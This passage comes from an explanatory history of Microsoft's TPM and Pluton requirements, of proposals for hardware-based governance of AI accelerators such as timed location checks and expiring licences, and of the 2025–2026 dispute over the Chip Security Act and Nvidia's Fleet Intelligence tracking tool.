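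These companies had commercial reasons to hesitate. Dell and Lenovo sold business PCs partly on their own security features, and Intel already had a firmware TPM, so Pluton would have replaced technology they controlled with Microsoft's. Their public statements don't suggest that they were responding to privacy campaigners.

In October 2026 Microsoft revised its documentation to say that Pluton no longer serves as the TPM on AMD and Qualcomm processors introduced from 2026 onwards. These processors instead use a firmware TPM from the chip maker or a separate TPM chip, as Intel's do. WinFuture's *Neue Windows-Hardware* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave no reason, and lists compatibility problems and difficulties at individual hardware partners among the possible causes. Older PCs that use Pluton as their TPM keep full support, and new processors still include Pluton for other tasks. In earlier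 guidance, Microsoft had encouraged owners of PCs with Pluton to make it their default TPM.

### Why the dates moved and the requirement stayed

Campaigners mostly asked for more time. US PIRG wanted longer support, and Klein wanted free updates until few people still used Windows 10. Microsoft could make concessions on the price and end date of Windows 10 updates without changing Windows 11's TPM requirement or its list of supported processors.

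The concessions also cost Microsoft little beyond the lost $30 fees and some delayed upgrades, because it had already committed to producing Windows 10 updates for paying businesses until October 2028. In Europe, it also had a legal risk to avoid. Protest may deserve less credit for the extra year in 2026, because a memory shortage had made new PCs much more expensive, which Sims thought might have influenced Microsoft.

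Relaxing the requirement would have forced Microsoft to support older processors and drivers for years, and software makers could not have relied on every Windows 11 PC having a TPM. IBM and Dell had in effect joined the protest over the Pentium III serial number, but PC makers had no reason to do so this time, since they had been fitting TPMs since 2016 and hoped to sell replacement PCs. Customers had little leverage because most needed Windows programs and could not easily move to Linux.

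Microsoft also benefited from the passage of time. Buyers of new PCs meet the requirement without doing anything, so the group it harms shrinks every year. By October 2028, when the last business updates are due to end, most of the computers that the processor list excluded will be at least ten years old.

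## Proposals to build governance features into AI accelerators, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions in AI accelerators that would help verify or enforce rules on how the chips are used. The proposals start with parts that manufacturers fitted for other reasons, much as Microsoft made the TPM a condition of Windows 11 when most recent PCs already had one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, warned that keeping AI from hostile users without export controls could require intrusive surveillance, and suggested that the mechanisms might offer a better trade-off.

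The most immediate use is against smuggling. The US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) includes one estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is very uncertain because researchers know only about discovered schemes.

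### What the chips already contain

Nvidia's H100 has a fused key and can sign reports about its firmware. It also supports confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data so that the company running the machine cannot read it. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, the chip has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data sent to other chips and power use.

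These parts protect customers or help engineers find out why a program is slow, but the proposals would use them to check on the customer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that chip security has mostly protected users from attackers, but here "the users themselves could be attackers".

### Locating a chip by timing its reply

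Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a challenge to a chip and the signed reply arrives 10 ms later, the signal took at most 5 ms each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server. Each extra millisecond in the round trip raises that limit by 100 km.

Suppose a data centre in Kuala Lumpur has bought a chip that nobody may send on to China. A check from a server in Singapore, about 300 km away, would run like this:

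1. The server sends a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its fused key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. It converts the time into a maximum distance.

Over a perfectly straight cable the round trip would take 3 ms. Real cables wind, routers delay traffic and the chip needs time to sign, so the reply might take 10 ms. That shows only that the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. This rules out mainland China and Hainan, the island off its south coast, which is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. Jakarta, about 900 km away, remains possible, but a second server in Bangkok can rule it out. If that server gets a reply in 13 ms, the chip is within 1,300 km of Bangkok, which is about 2,300 km from Jakarta.

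Ordinary delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst about any chip that might be in a forbidden country, so an owner would gain little by slowing the replies on purpose. But the server cannot distinguish deliberate delay from a congested connection. If a reply takes 25 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 2,500 km of the server, an area that includes Hainan and part of the Chinese mainland, and somebody then has to investigate.

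Relaying the challenge does not help a smuggler either. Suppose he moves the chip to Shenzhen and leaves a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to forward messages. This would defeat an attestation that did not time the reply. But the challenge has to travel about 2,800 km from Singapore through Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, and the signature has to return the same way. The round trip takes at least 28 ms over fibre.

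A faster route is more useful to a smuggler, because it makes a chip appear closer than it is. Some systems convert time into distance using a speed taken from ordinary internet traffic, which is slower than light in a straight cable. At 100 km per millisecond, a 10 ms round trip gives an estimate of 500 km, but a smuggler who rents a direct private line could be 1,000 km away. Radio travels through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so the only limit he could never exceed with a 10 ms round trip is 1,500 km. An operator has to choose between a precise estimate that a well-equipped smuggler can falsify and a looser limit that he cannot. The looser limit is good enough in this example, because 1,500 km from Singapore is well short of Hainan.

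Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Light in fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so such accuracy probably requires a server close to the data centre. GPS is far more precise, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argued that timing signals is harder to fake and still precise enough to enforce export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* noted that GPS signals also do not get through the walls of data centres.

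### Meters, licences and limits on clusters

Other proposals concern what a chip does. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but Ansari notes that regulators must rely on the developers' own figures. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested that developers save snapshots of a model during training, which could help an inspector check their claims. A meter on the chip would count the operations directly.

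The cheapest way to build a meter is to adapt the chip's existing counters, but these were designed for debugging and users can reset them. A second design scatters 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to switch off part of it. With fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. A third design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything entering or leaving the accelerator. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip.

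None of these designs has a working prototype. In a January 2024 report for CNAS, Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use.

A meter also makes an expiring licence possible. RAND, an American research institute, proposed this in 2024 in a report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, and James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute worked out a detailed version:

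1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique number and the licence provider's public key, in memory that nobody can alter.
2. The provider signs a licence, for example "chip 4471, licence 6, 4 × 10¹⁵ clock cycles". A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use that up in about a month.
3. The chip checks the signature, its own number, and whether it has already used this licence or a later one.
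4. The meter counts down. At zero the chip stops, or runs slowly, until it receives licence 7.

The licence's signature prevents forgery, the chip's number stops an owner from using one licence on many chips, and the licence number stops the owner from using the same licence twice. Because the remote disable works through licence expiry, unplugging the network cable does not prevent it.

O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent, but that scheme unlocks extra functions, while the proposed one would apply to the chip's main work. They also suggest that chip companies could use hardware mechanisms to enforce their terms of service, for instance against customers who train AI on cheaper gaming cards. That may appeal to Nvidia, but a buyer who has followed the dispute over Deere's tractors would see it as a reason to object.

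RAND's other proposal was the fixed set, a group of chips that exchange data quickly with one another but slowly with anything outside. The owner could run smaller jobs but would struggle to train the largest models. A fixed set sends no reports and accepts no remote commands after it leaves the factory, so it raises fewer concerns about outside monitoring or control than a licence does. But it is less flexible, because chips in large clusters regularly fail and the owner has to be able to replace them. Better methods of training over slow connections would also make it less effective.

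### Prototypes and costs

Location checks are the furthest along because they mainly need software on chips that already have keys. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s that used servers rented from Google. In December 2025 TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional tool that Nvidia had shown privately. The tool estimated a chip's position from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA will Einsatzorte und Cloud-Zugriffe stärker kontrollieren* reports that by the end of November 2026 Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by Nvidia's own count. That figure shows that many operators could run the software, but it doesn't measure how often the software locates a chip correctly.

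The cost estimates are low but differ. IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer, also citing IAPS, reports that 100 to 500 new servers would be needed at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is small compared with the value of smuggled chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a deal in which smugglers sent more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia. At that price, $12.5 million would buy about 330 chips.

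IAPS estimated that a systematic rollout could take as little as six months. Others thought this unrealistic, since major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. Petrie replied that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already inside the processors, so the work would mostly be in software. The longer estimate fits meters and licences, which need new circuits, so the two sides disagree less than it appears.

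In September 2026 CSET published the most thorough comparison so far of ways to locate chips, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they had looked at inspections in person, by post and by video, at inventory software, and at three ways of finding a chip remotely. Only in-person inspections and timed replies met all four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

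The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios under varying conditions, calculating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspectors did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario. This is strong evidence about which method is cheaper, but the simulations could not establish how many smugglers would give up, which Feldgoise called unknowable. He recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

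### Tampering and new points of attack

The timing argument holds only if the key is still in the chip. If a smuggler can extract it, he can load it into another device in Kuala Lumpur, and that device will answer every challenge promptly while the real chip runs in Shenzhen. O'Gara and colleagues consider it essential that owners cannot read the keys, and warn that the electron microscopes and ion beams used to extract them are getting cheaper.

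Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 1,000 chips would have to extract 1,000 keys. But if he found a flaw that let software read the keys, extracting each additional one would take almost no effort. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel proposed recognising each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead of a key. Their method re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small tests. The fingerprint would also be an identifier that the manufacturer had not issued and the owner could not replace.

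Stronger physical protection brings a risk of false alarms. O'Gara and colleagues discuss sealed enclosures that wipe the keys when someone opens them, and even a reactive layer that would burn the chip. If such an enclosure gave one false alarm per chip every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day. Ansari would settle for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because no chip can resist every attack by a government. That standard is realistic, but it works only if someone inspects the chips.

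Critics also argue that a feature meant to catch smugglers could expose honest owners. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raised this objection in May 2025 and warned of false alarms and faked locations. O'Gara and colleagues concede much of the objection. They expect attackers to target the servers that time the replies, and any agency with the power to restrict chips. An intruder who stopped a licence provider from issuing renewals could halt every chip that depended on it. Some AI companies also keep their most sensitive machines off the internet, so those machines could not answer a distant server without a new connection.

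Ordinary monitoring software already exposes chip identifiers. In October 2026 the security firm Lava reported finding more than 12,000 GPUs whose operators had left Nvidia's monitoring tool open to the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Anyone could read the chips' models and unique identifiers without a password. The GPUs included 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips at Chinese network addresses, though Lava cautioned that the addresses did not prove where the chips were, because traffic can pass through a proxy.

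Supporters reply that even an imperfect location check adds a layer of defence and helps officials decide where to investigate. This answers the complaint that smugglers will fake their location, but not owners' worries about intruders, because the check protects the export rules while giving owners another connection to secure.

Even a correct location does not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. IAPS accepted this in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which treats location, user and use as separate things to verify.

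### Clipper and the proposed safeguards

Supporters of the mechanisms prefer to cite features that people accepted. The CNAS report of January 2024 mentioned the iPhone's block on unauthorised apps and the TPM checks in online games. These examples show that the technology works, but they don't reliably indicate how owners would react to the new uses. Honest players want the game to check their opponents, and Doctorow had blamed similar technology for taking control of phones away from their owners.

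O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp from RAND, attribute Clipper's failure to privacy fears and to technical weaknesses that could have led to leaks. They conclude that any plan to monitor AI hardware needs strong protection against abuse by governments. They omit the companies' warnings about foreign sales, which Jarvis and Martin considered decisive. This omission affects their remedies, most of which would do more to reassure American companies about the US government than to reassure foreign buyers.

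CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, rejects the nickname "Clipper Chip 2.0" for the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks. It argues that the bill creates no way to decrypt anything, and that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The first point is right and important, because a stolen location key would not decrypt anyone's messages. The second is weaker, because Clipper also kept its keys from the police until they had a court order, and a government can order a company to hand over its data.

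The first proposed safeguard is to collect nothing about the work a chip does. A location check can meet this standard, since it needs only a signature and a time. Nvidia's software also signs and sends the chip's power use, temperature and configuration to Nvidia, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which draws on The Register. Power use over time could reveal when a company is training a model. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could enforce agreed rules themselves and report nothing. This would reduce some surveillance but increase control, which many of the owners in this history opposed at least as strongly.

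Some proponents want information to leave a chip only with the owner's knowledge and consent, ideally. CNAS (2025) likewise recommended a feature that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. Consent means less when a buyer cannot get the chip without agreeing, as the European data protection authorities said of the TPM in 2004.

Publishing the design of the governance mechanism, but not of the whole chip, would let outsiders look for hidden functions. Petrie and colleagues recommend starting from the open-source designs OpenTitan or Caliptra. Hidden functions could still be added at the factory, and *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a University of Oxford study, found that no single technique gives sufficient protection against this.

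The restriction to data-centre chips would spare the most people. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. Households do not buy them, and server owners accepted Intel's inventory number without protest. But the rules could later cover consumer hardware. American export restrictions have covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card, since 2023, and O'Gara and colleagues expect that cheaper hardware may one day be able to train dangerous models. They recommend reviewing the rules at least once a year.

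Some proposals offer sellers something in return for adding security features. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would tighten export controls only for chips without them. The White House tried a similar bargain in October 1996, letting companies export stronger encryption if they promised to build in key recovery. In September 1998 it announced that it would drop the condition. Foreign customers could buy encryption elsewhere in the 1990s, but buyers of AI chips had fewer alternatives in 2025, when Transformer judged Huawei and its Chinese competitors to be far behind in quality and scale.

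Shared control is the safeguard that best addresses foreign distrust. Clipper split each key between two agencies, but both belonged to the American government. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could reject any change to its mechanism unless several countries had approved it, and they note that licences issued jointly by several parties still need research. Baker's similar idea of letting other countries hold Clipper keys never became a detailed plan.

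## The dispute over tracking AI accelerators, 2025 to December 2026

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling his company's AI chips into China. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* contrasted this remark with a new bill in Congress that would make chip companies verify the location of their exported chips. By December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law, and Nvidia was requiring some customers abroad to use location software.

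Huang's claim was already hard to defend. Transformer later gathered the evidence from that year. *The New York Times* had found vendors in a Shenzhen market openly selling H100s, Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly connected to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and the *Financial Times* had traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald of IAPS explained that smugglers usually use a shell company in Malaysia or another third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Because the first sale is legal, checks at the American border do not catch the smuggling.

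### What the bill said

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. A week later Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives, with three more sponsors from each party according to FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that backs the bill. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025):

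1. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before anyone exported them.
2. Anyone with an export licence would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had passed to a different user or had been tampered with.
3. The department could keep a record of every exported chip, with its location and current user.
4. Within a year it would study further mechanisms, and it would then have to require any that it found appropriate.

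The study in the fourth step had to cover ways to verify what work a chip was doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of chips acquired illegally. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* took this to mean that Commerce would consider slowing a chip down or fitting it with a kill switch. That was a fair reading, because a method that changes what a smuggled chip can do after it has left its owner's hands is a remote disable.

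The sponsors soon dropped the idea. The 15 July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) removed both parts of the study and added a disclaimer. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a longer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, July 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
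|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year, following a study due in 210 days |
| Accepted methods | Location verification by software, firmware, hardware or physical means | Inspections, company certifications, timed replies, or another method Commerce approves | Nearly the same list |
| Later additions | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
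| Changing what a smuggled chip can do | Commerce must study it | Removed | Absent |
| Disclaimer on kill switches and geofencing | None | Yes | Yes |
| Record of chips and their users | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with wider powers to demand information |
| Waiver | None | Only after an export rule on foreign-made chips has fallen short | Three conditions and 30 days' notice to Congress |

The Chip Security Act includes a disclaimer that nothing in it may be construed to "direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means making a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* overstates the disclaimer when it says that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. The June 2026 text lets Commerce require any enhancement that it finds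 appropriate. If Commerce decided in 2029 that exported chips should stop working when they leave their approved country, it could argue that it was using this power without a direction from Congress. A court might well reject that argument, since Congress is unlikely to have named kill switches if it was content for Commerce to order them. But the sponsors did not write that the Secretary "may not" require them.

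The text also undercuts CAIS Action Fund's assurance that companies would hold the location data. Each version lets Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and the June 2026 version lets it demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards or distributes the chips. Commerce might never use the power to keep this record, which would not cover what users compute.

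Other changes made the bill easier to comply with. The trade associations had raised the case of machines kept off the internet, and the later drafts let operators of such machines use inspections or certificates from an American company that controls the chips. The June 2026 amendment also bars any requirement for location checks that need physical changes to hardware, and it exempts ordinary processors, network switches, chips not meant for data centres and everything inside the United States.

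In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore using location verification on advanced chips, which helped the bill, though the plan did not endorse it. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), TechNet and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider. Their letter, quoted in Transformer, called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility review first. The groups also wanted proof that the technology worked at global scale. CAIS Action Fund replied that companies were opposing deployment and then citing the lack of deployment as evidence against the idea. The reply is partly fair, but a trial in one or two countries would have given the associations some of what they wanted without a worldwide rule.

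### The H20 and "no backdoors"

Nvidia designed the H20, a slower relative of the H100, to comply with US limits on exports to China. The US government restricted the H20 too in April 2025, then relented in July. The Cyberspace Administration of China then summoned Nvidia, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*.

The regulator announced the meeting on 31 July. According to the news report *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the regulator said Nvidia's chips had serious security problems and claimed that American AI experts had "revealed" that the chips could track location and be shut down remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reported that the regulator demanded documentation of the alleged backdoor.

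The regulator published no technical findings. Its accusation did not distinguish between features some Americans wanted to add to chips and features Nvidia had already built in. A fused key alone does not locate a chip, and no public evidence showed that anyone was running location checks on H20s in China. No one has demonstrated a shutdown command either. The worry was still understandable. A bill before the Senate directed the Commerce Department to study ways of changing what smuggled chips could do, and the House sponsors had removed that passage from their own draft only sixteen days before the summons.

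Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded the following week with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that the company's chips contained any of the three and argued that they never should. He was addressing both Beijing, which suspected that the features existed, and some people in Washington who wanted them. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides that the owner shouldn't be driving.

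Nvidia's statement emphasized the Clipper chip, which the company said had "fundamental flaws" that could let malicious parties tamper with it. This exaggerates the history, because the flaw Blaze found did not expose anyone's calls. Clipper's lesson about losing foreign customers supported Nvidia's case better, and the company touched on it when it warned that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

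Reber also rejected the comparison with phone tracking and remote wiping, which he described as optional software features under the user's control. He wrote that Nvidia supported diagnostic and monitoring software used with the customer's knowledge and consent. This position left room for location software that customers could refuse. Transformer pointed out that timing a chip's replies needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and that the bill required neither. In its view, Nvidia grouped the three together because any of them could damage overseas customers' trust in the company.

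### What Chinese buyers did next

Chinese officials began steering companies away from Nvidia's chips without waiting for Nvidia to prove its case. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, China's internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that data centres with state funding could use only domestic AI chips. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, out of total revenue of more than $50 billion.

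Suspicion of backdoors explains some of this. A security regulator was in charge, and a government worried about sabotage would discourage the use of a foreign chip in government work first. Suspicion explains the later steps less well. The rule for state-funded data centres covered foreign AI chips in general, regardless of any allegations about them. The *Financial Times* reported that officials blocked the RTX Pro 6000D after concluding that Chinese processors now matched the chips Nvidia was allowed to sell there. It had also reported that Chinese leaders took offence when the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the US wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to its technology. That concern is about dependence, which could develop even if the chips had no hidden functions.

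The timing supports the same conclusion. The regulator raised the alarm over the H20 when American sales were about to resume and Chinese chip makers faced losing customers they had just gained. Meanwhile, smugglers kept finding Chinese buyers for Nvidia's better chips, which were as likely as the H20 to contain a backdoor. Those buyers were private companies and may have cared less about the risk than their government did, but they evidently did not expect the chips to shut down.

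In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. TRT World reported that analysts doubted Beijing would let companies buy it. A year later Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, according to the Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland. But it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026. Beijing would probably not have let in that many if it were convinced that American chips could spy on it or switch themselves off.

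Industrial policy therefore explains most of the buying decisions, and the alleged backdoor gave officials a reason they could state in public. Huawei gained from those decisions. It shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall column opposing the bill. No American law yet required chips to report their location, so tracking cannot have caused those gains. Talk of tracking could still have contributed, but export controls and Chinese subsidies are much larger causes.

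### An optional tool

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software became public in December 2025, four months after the company's statement against backdoors, and showed that location software was practical. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could identify which country a chip was in, but did not confirm whether it would help against smuggling.

The tool became generally available in May 2026. An operator installs a small program, or agent, on each server, and it sends data from the GPUs to an Nvidia cloud service. Nvidia's attestation service also checks that the chips and their firmware are genuine. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the agent is open source and can only read data, and the cryptographic check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the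 older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

An owner who doubts Nvidia can inspect the agent to see what it collects, which was never possible with Intel's Management Engine. The agent's main weakness as a tool against smuggling is that somebody has to install it. A smuggler will not, so his chips will never appear in Nvidia's records. Such software can find a diverted chip only if someone expects reports from that chip and investigates when they do not arrive. The June 2026 amendment would therefore allow Commerce to demand a report whenever a company cannot confirm that a chip is still where it should be.

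### A unanimous vote and a divided industry

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The vote came alongside a committee report that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, and alongside new prosecutions. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions an indictment in November 2025 over chips allegedly sent to China through Thailand and Malaysia, and charges in March 2026 against three people accused of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. Even if prosecutors proved only part of this, Nvidia could no longer tenably claim there was "no evidence" of diversion. By October it was saying instead that the known diversion was insignificant beside the computing power China already had.

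The committee's version included more provisions favorable to industry. According to FDD Action, it required consultation with companies and other interested parties, and a yearly assessment of how American chips were competing with foreign ones. The SIA, whose members include Nvidia, still opposed it, calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

The claim that the tracking methods were "untested" was right for large deployments, and nobody had tried timed replies or Nvidia's tool against determined smugglers. The claim that they were "infeasible" was much harder to defend, because the bill would allow an inspector to check chips against a list of serial numbers. That method is expensive, but data centre operators have been counting their equipment for decades.

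Opponents had a stronger argument about losing customers. The Townhall column is by a former congressman who voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He recalls that foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the American rules, and he fears that buyers will do the same with AI chips. The precedent shows that customers can leave, but it concerns licences for the sale itself. A location check applies after the government has allowed a sale, and it could help keep customers if it made officials more willing to approve sales.

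Supporters of tracking also warn about losing buyers to Chinese suppliers. CAIS Action Fund argues that without a way to find smuggled chips, Washington will restrict exports to whole regions where smuggling is common, which would drive buyers towards those suppliers faster than tracking would. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, makes the conservative case for tracking on other grounds, describing it as a light rule that lets each company choose its method.

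In November 2026 Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, in effect, that of course they could comply. Infobae reports that, according to Foster, they never put anything in writing. It adds that he did not ask why Nvidia had not adopted tracking voluntarily, and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account helps his bill, so it needs some caution, but it fits what Nvidia had said elsewhere. CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia has since built software that does much of this.

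If Foster is right, Nvidia let its trade association claim that locating chips was infeasible while conceding in private that it could be done. The association may have been speaking for members with less software and fewer engineers, who would find the requirement harder to meet. Nvidia also had reason to stay quiet, because publicly admitting that it could locate its chips would have pleased Congress and confirmed Beijing's suspicions.

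### From optional to required

The bill's sponsors tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress always passes. On 15 July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a report reposted on Sen. Jim Banks' website, said the Senate version would include the sponsors' bill and two related measures. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chip-making equipment. The Senate had just failed to open debate on its defence bill because Democrats objected to the war with Iran and to the cost. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

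In November 2026 Nvidia faced a compliance crisis over Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation in the US for allegedly smuggling chips to China, and Huang gave up his post for eleven days. Megaspeed says it obeys export law. Foster said the affair had increased support for his bill. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the three measures in the final package, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The Trump administration had given lawmakers technical comments on one measure and added provisions to another, but had endorsed none of them.

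Nvidia was already making its software less optional. Early in the month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the US, companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators, to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* described the rule as covering some of these companies. Providers would use the tool to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they had and where, and Nvidia would continue to inspect sites in person after delivery.

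TecnoAndroid found no starting date in the announcement and no explanation of how auditors would verify a location. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* noted that Nvidia had not said what would happen to a provider that refused. By one rough estimate, the service covered far fewer GPUs than smugglers had sent to China in 2024 and 2025.

The new rule is hard to reconcile with the position Nvidia took in August 2025. Fleet Intelligence is still software that customers know about, and nothing suggests that it can stop a chip. But Nvidia had defended such tools on the ground that customers control them and consent to them. A provider that must install one to keep its supplier has little control over the decision, and the customers who rent its chips have even less. The tool also goes beyond what the bill would require. A provider could comply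 with the bill through an inspection and a list, whereas Fleet Intelligence continuously sends operating data to an American company.

Commerce had tightened its own rules eleven days earlier. Since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the aim is to stop Chinese firms from using third countries to rent chips they cannot import. This partly supports CAIS Action Fund's warning that Washington would restrict whole regions if it could not track chips. But it does not show that tracking would have prevented the restriction, because location checks cannot show who is renting a chip.

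### Buyers, Beijing and the missing protest

Few foreign buyers have spoken publicly about the tracking itself. The closest to a buyer's view comes from Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American server seller with a base in Malaysia. He told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". His complaint was about the licences, and he would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get their chips approved.

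He gave that answer as a seller, and some of his customers may feel differently. Buyers with few alternatives would also be expected to behave this way. If Huawei's chips improve enough, a provider in Kuala Lumpur may start to mind the software.

According to a *South China Morning Post* report carried by *The Korea Times*, China has repeatedly denounced the three bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons. China also dismissed the espionage allegations around Nvidia as a smear. These complaints are about being denied chips and equipment, while the accusation of July 2025 was about the dangers of using them. A government can hold both views, but one that believed American chips were deliberately compromised would have less reason to protest at losing them.

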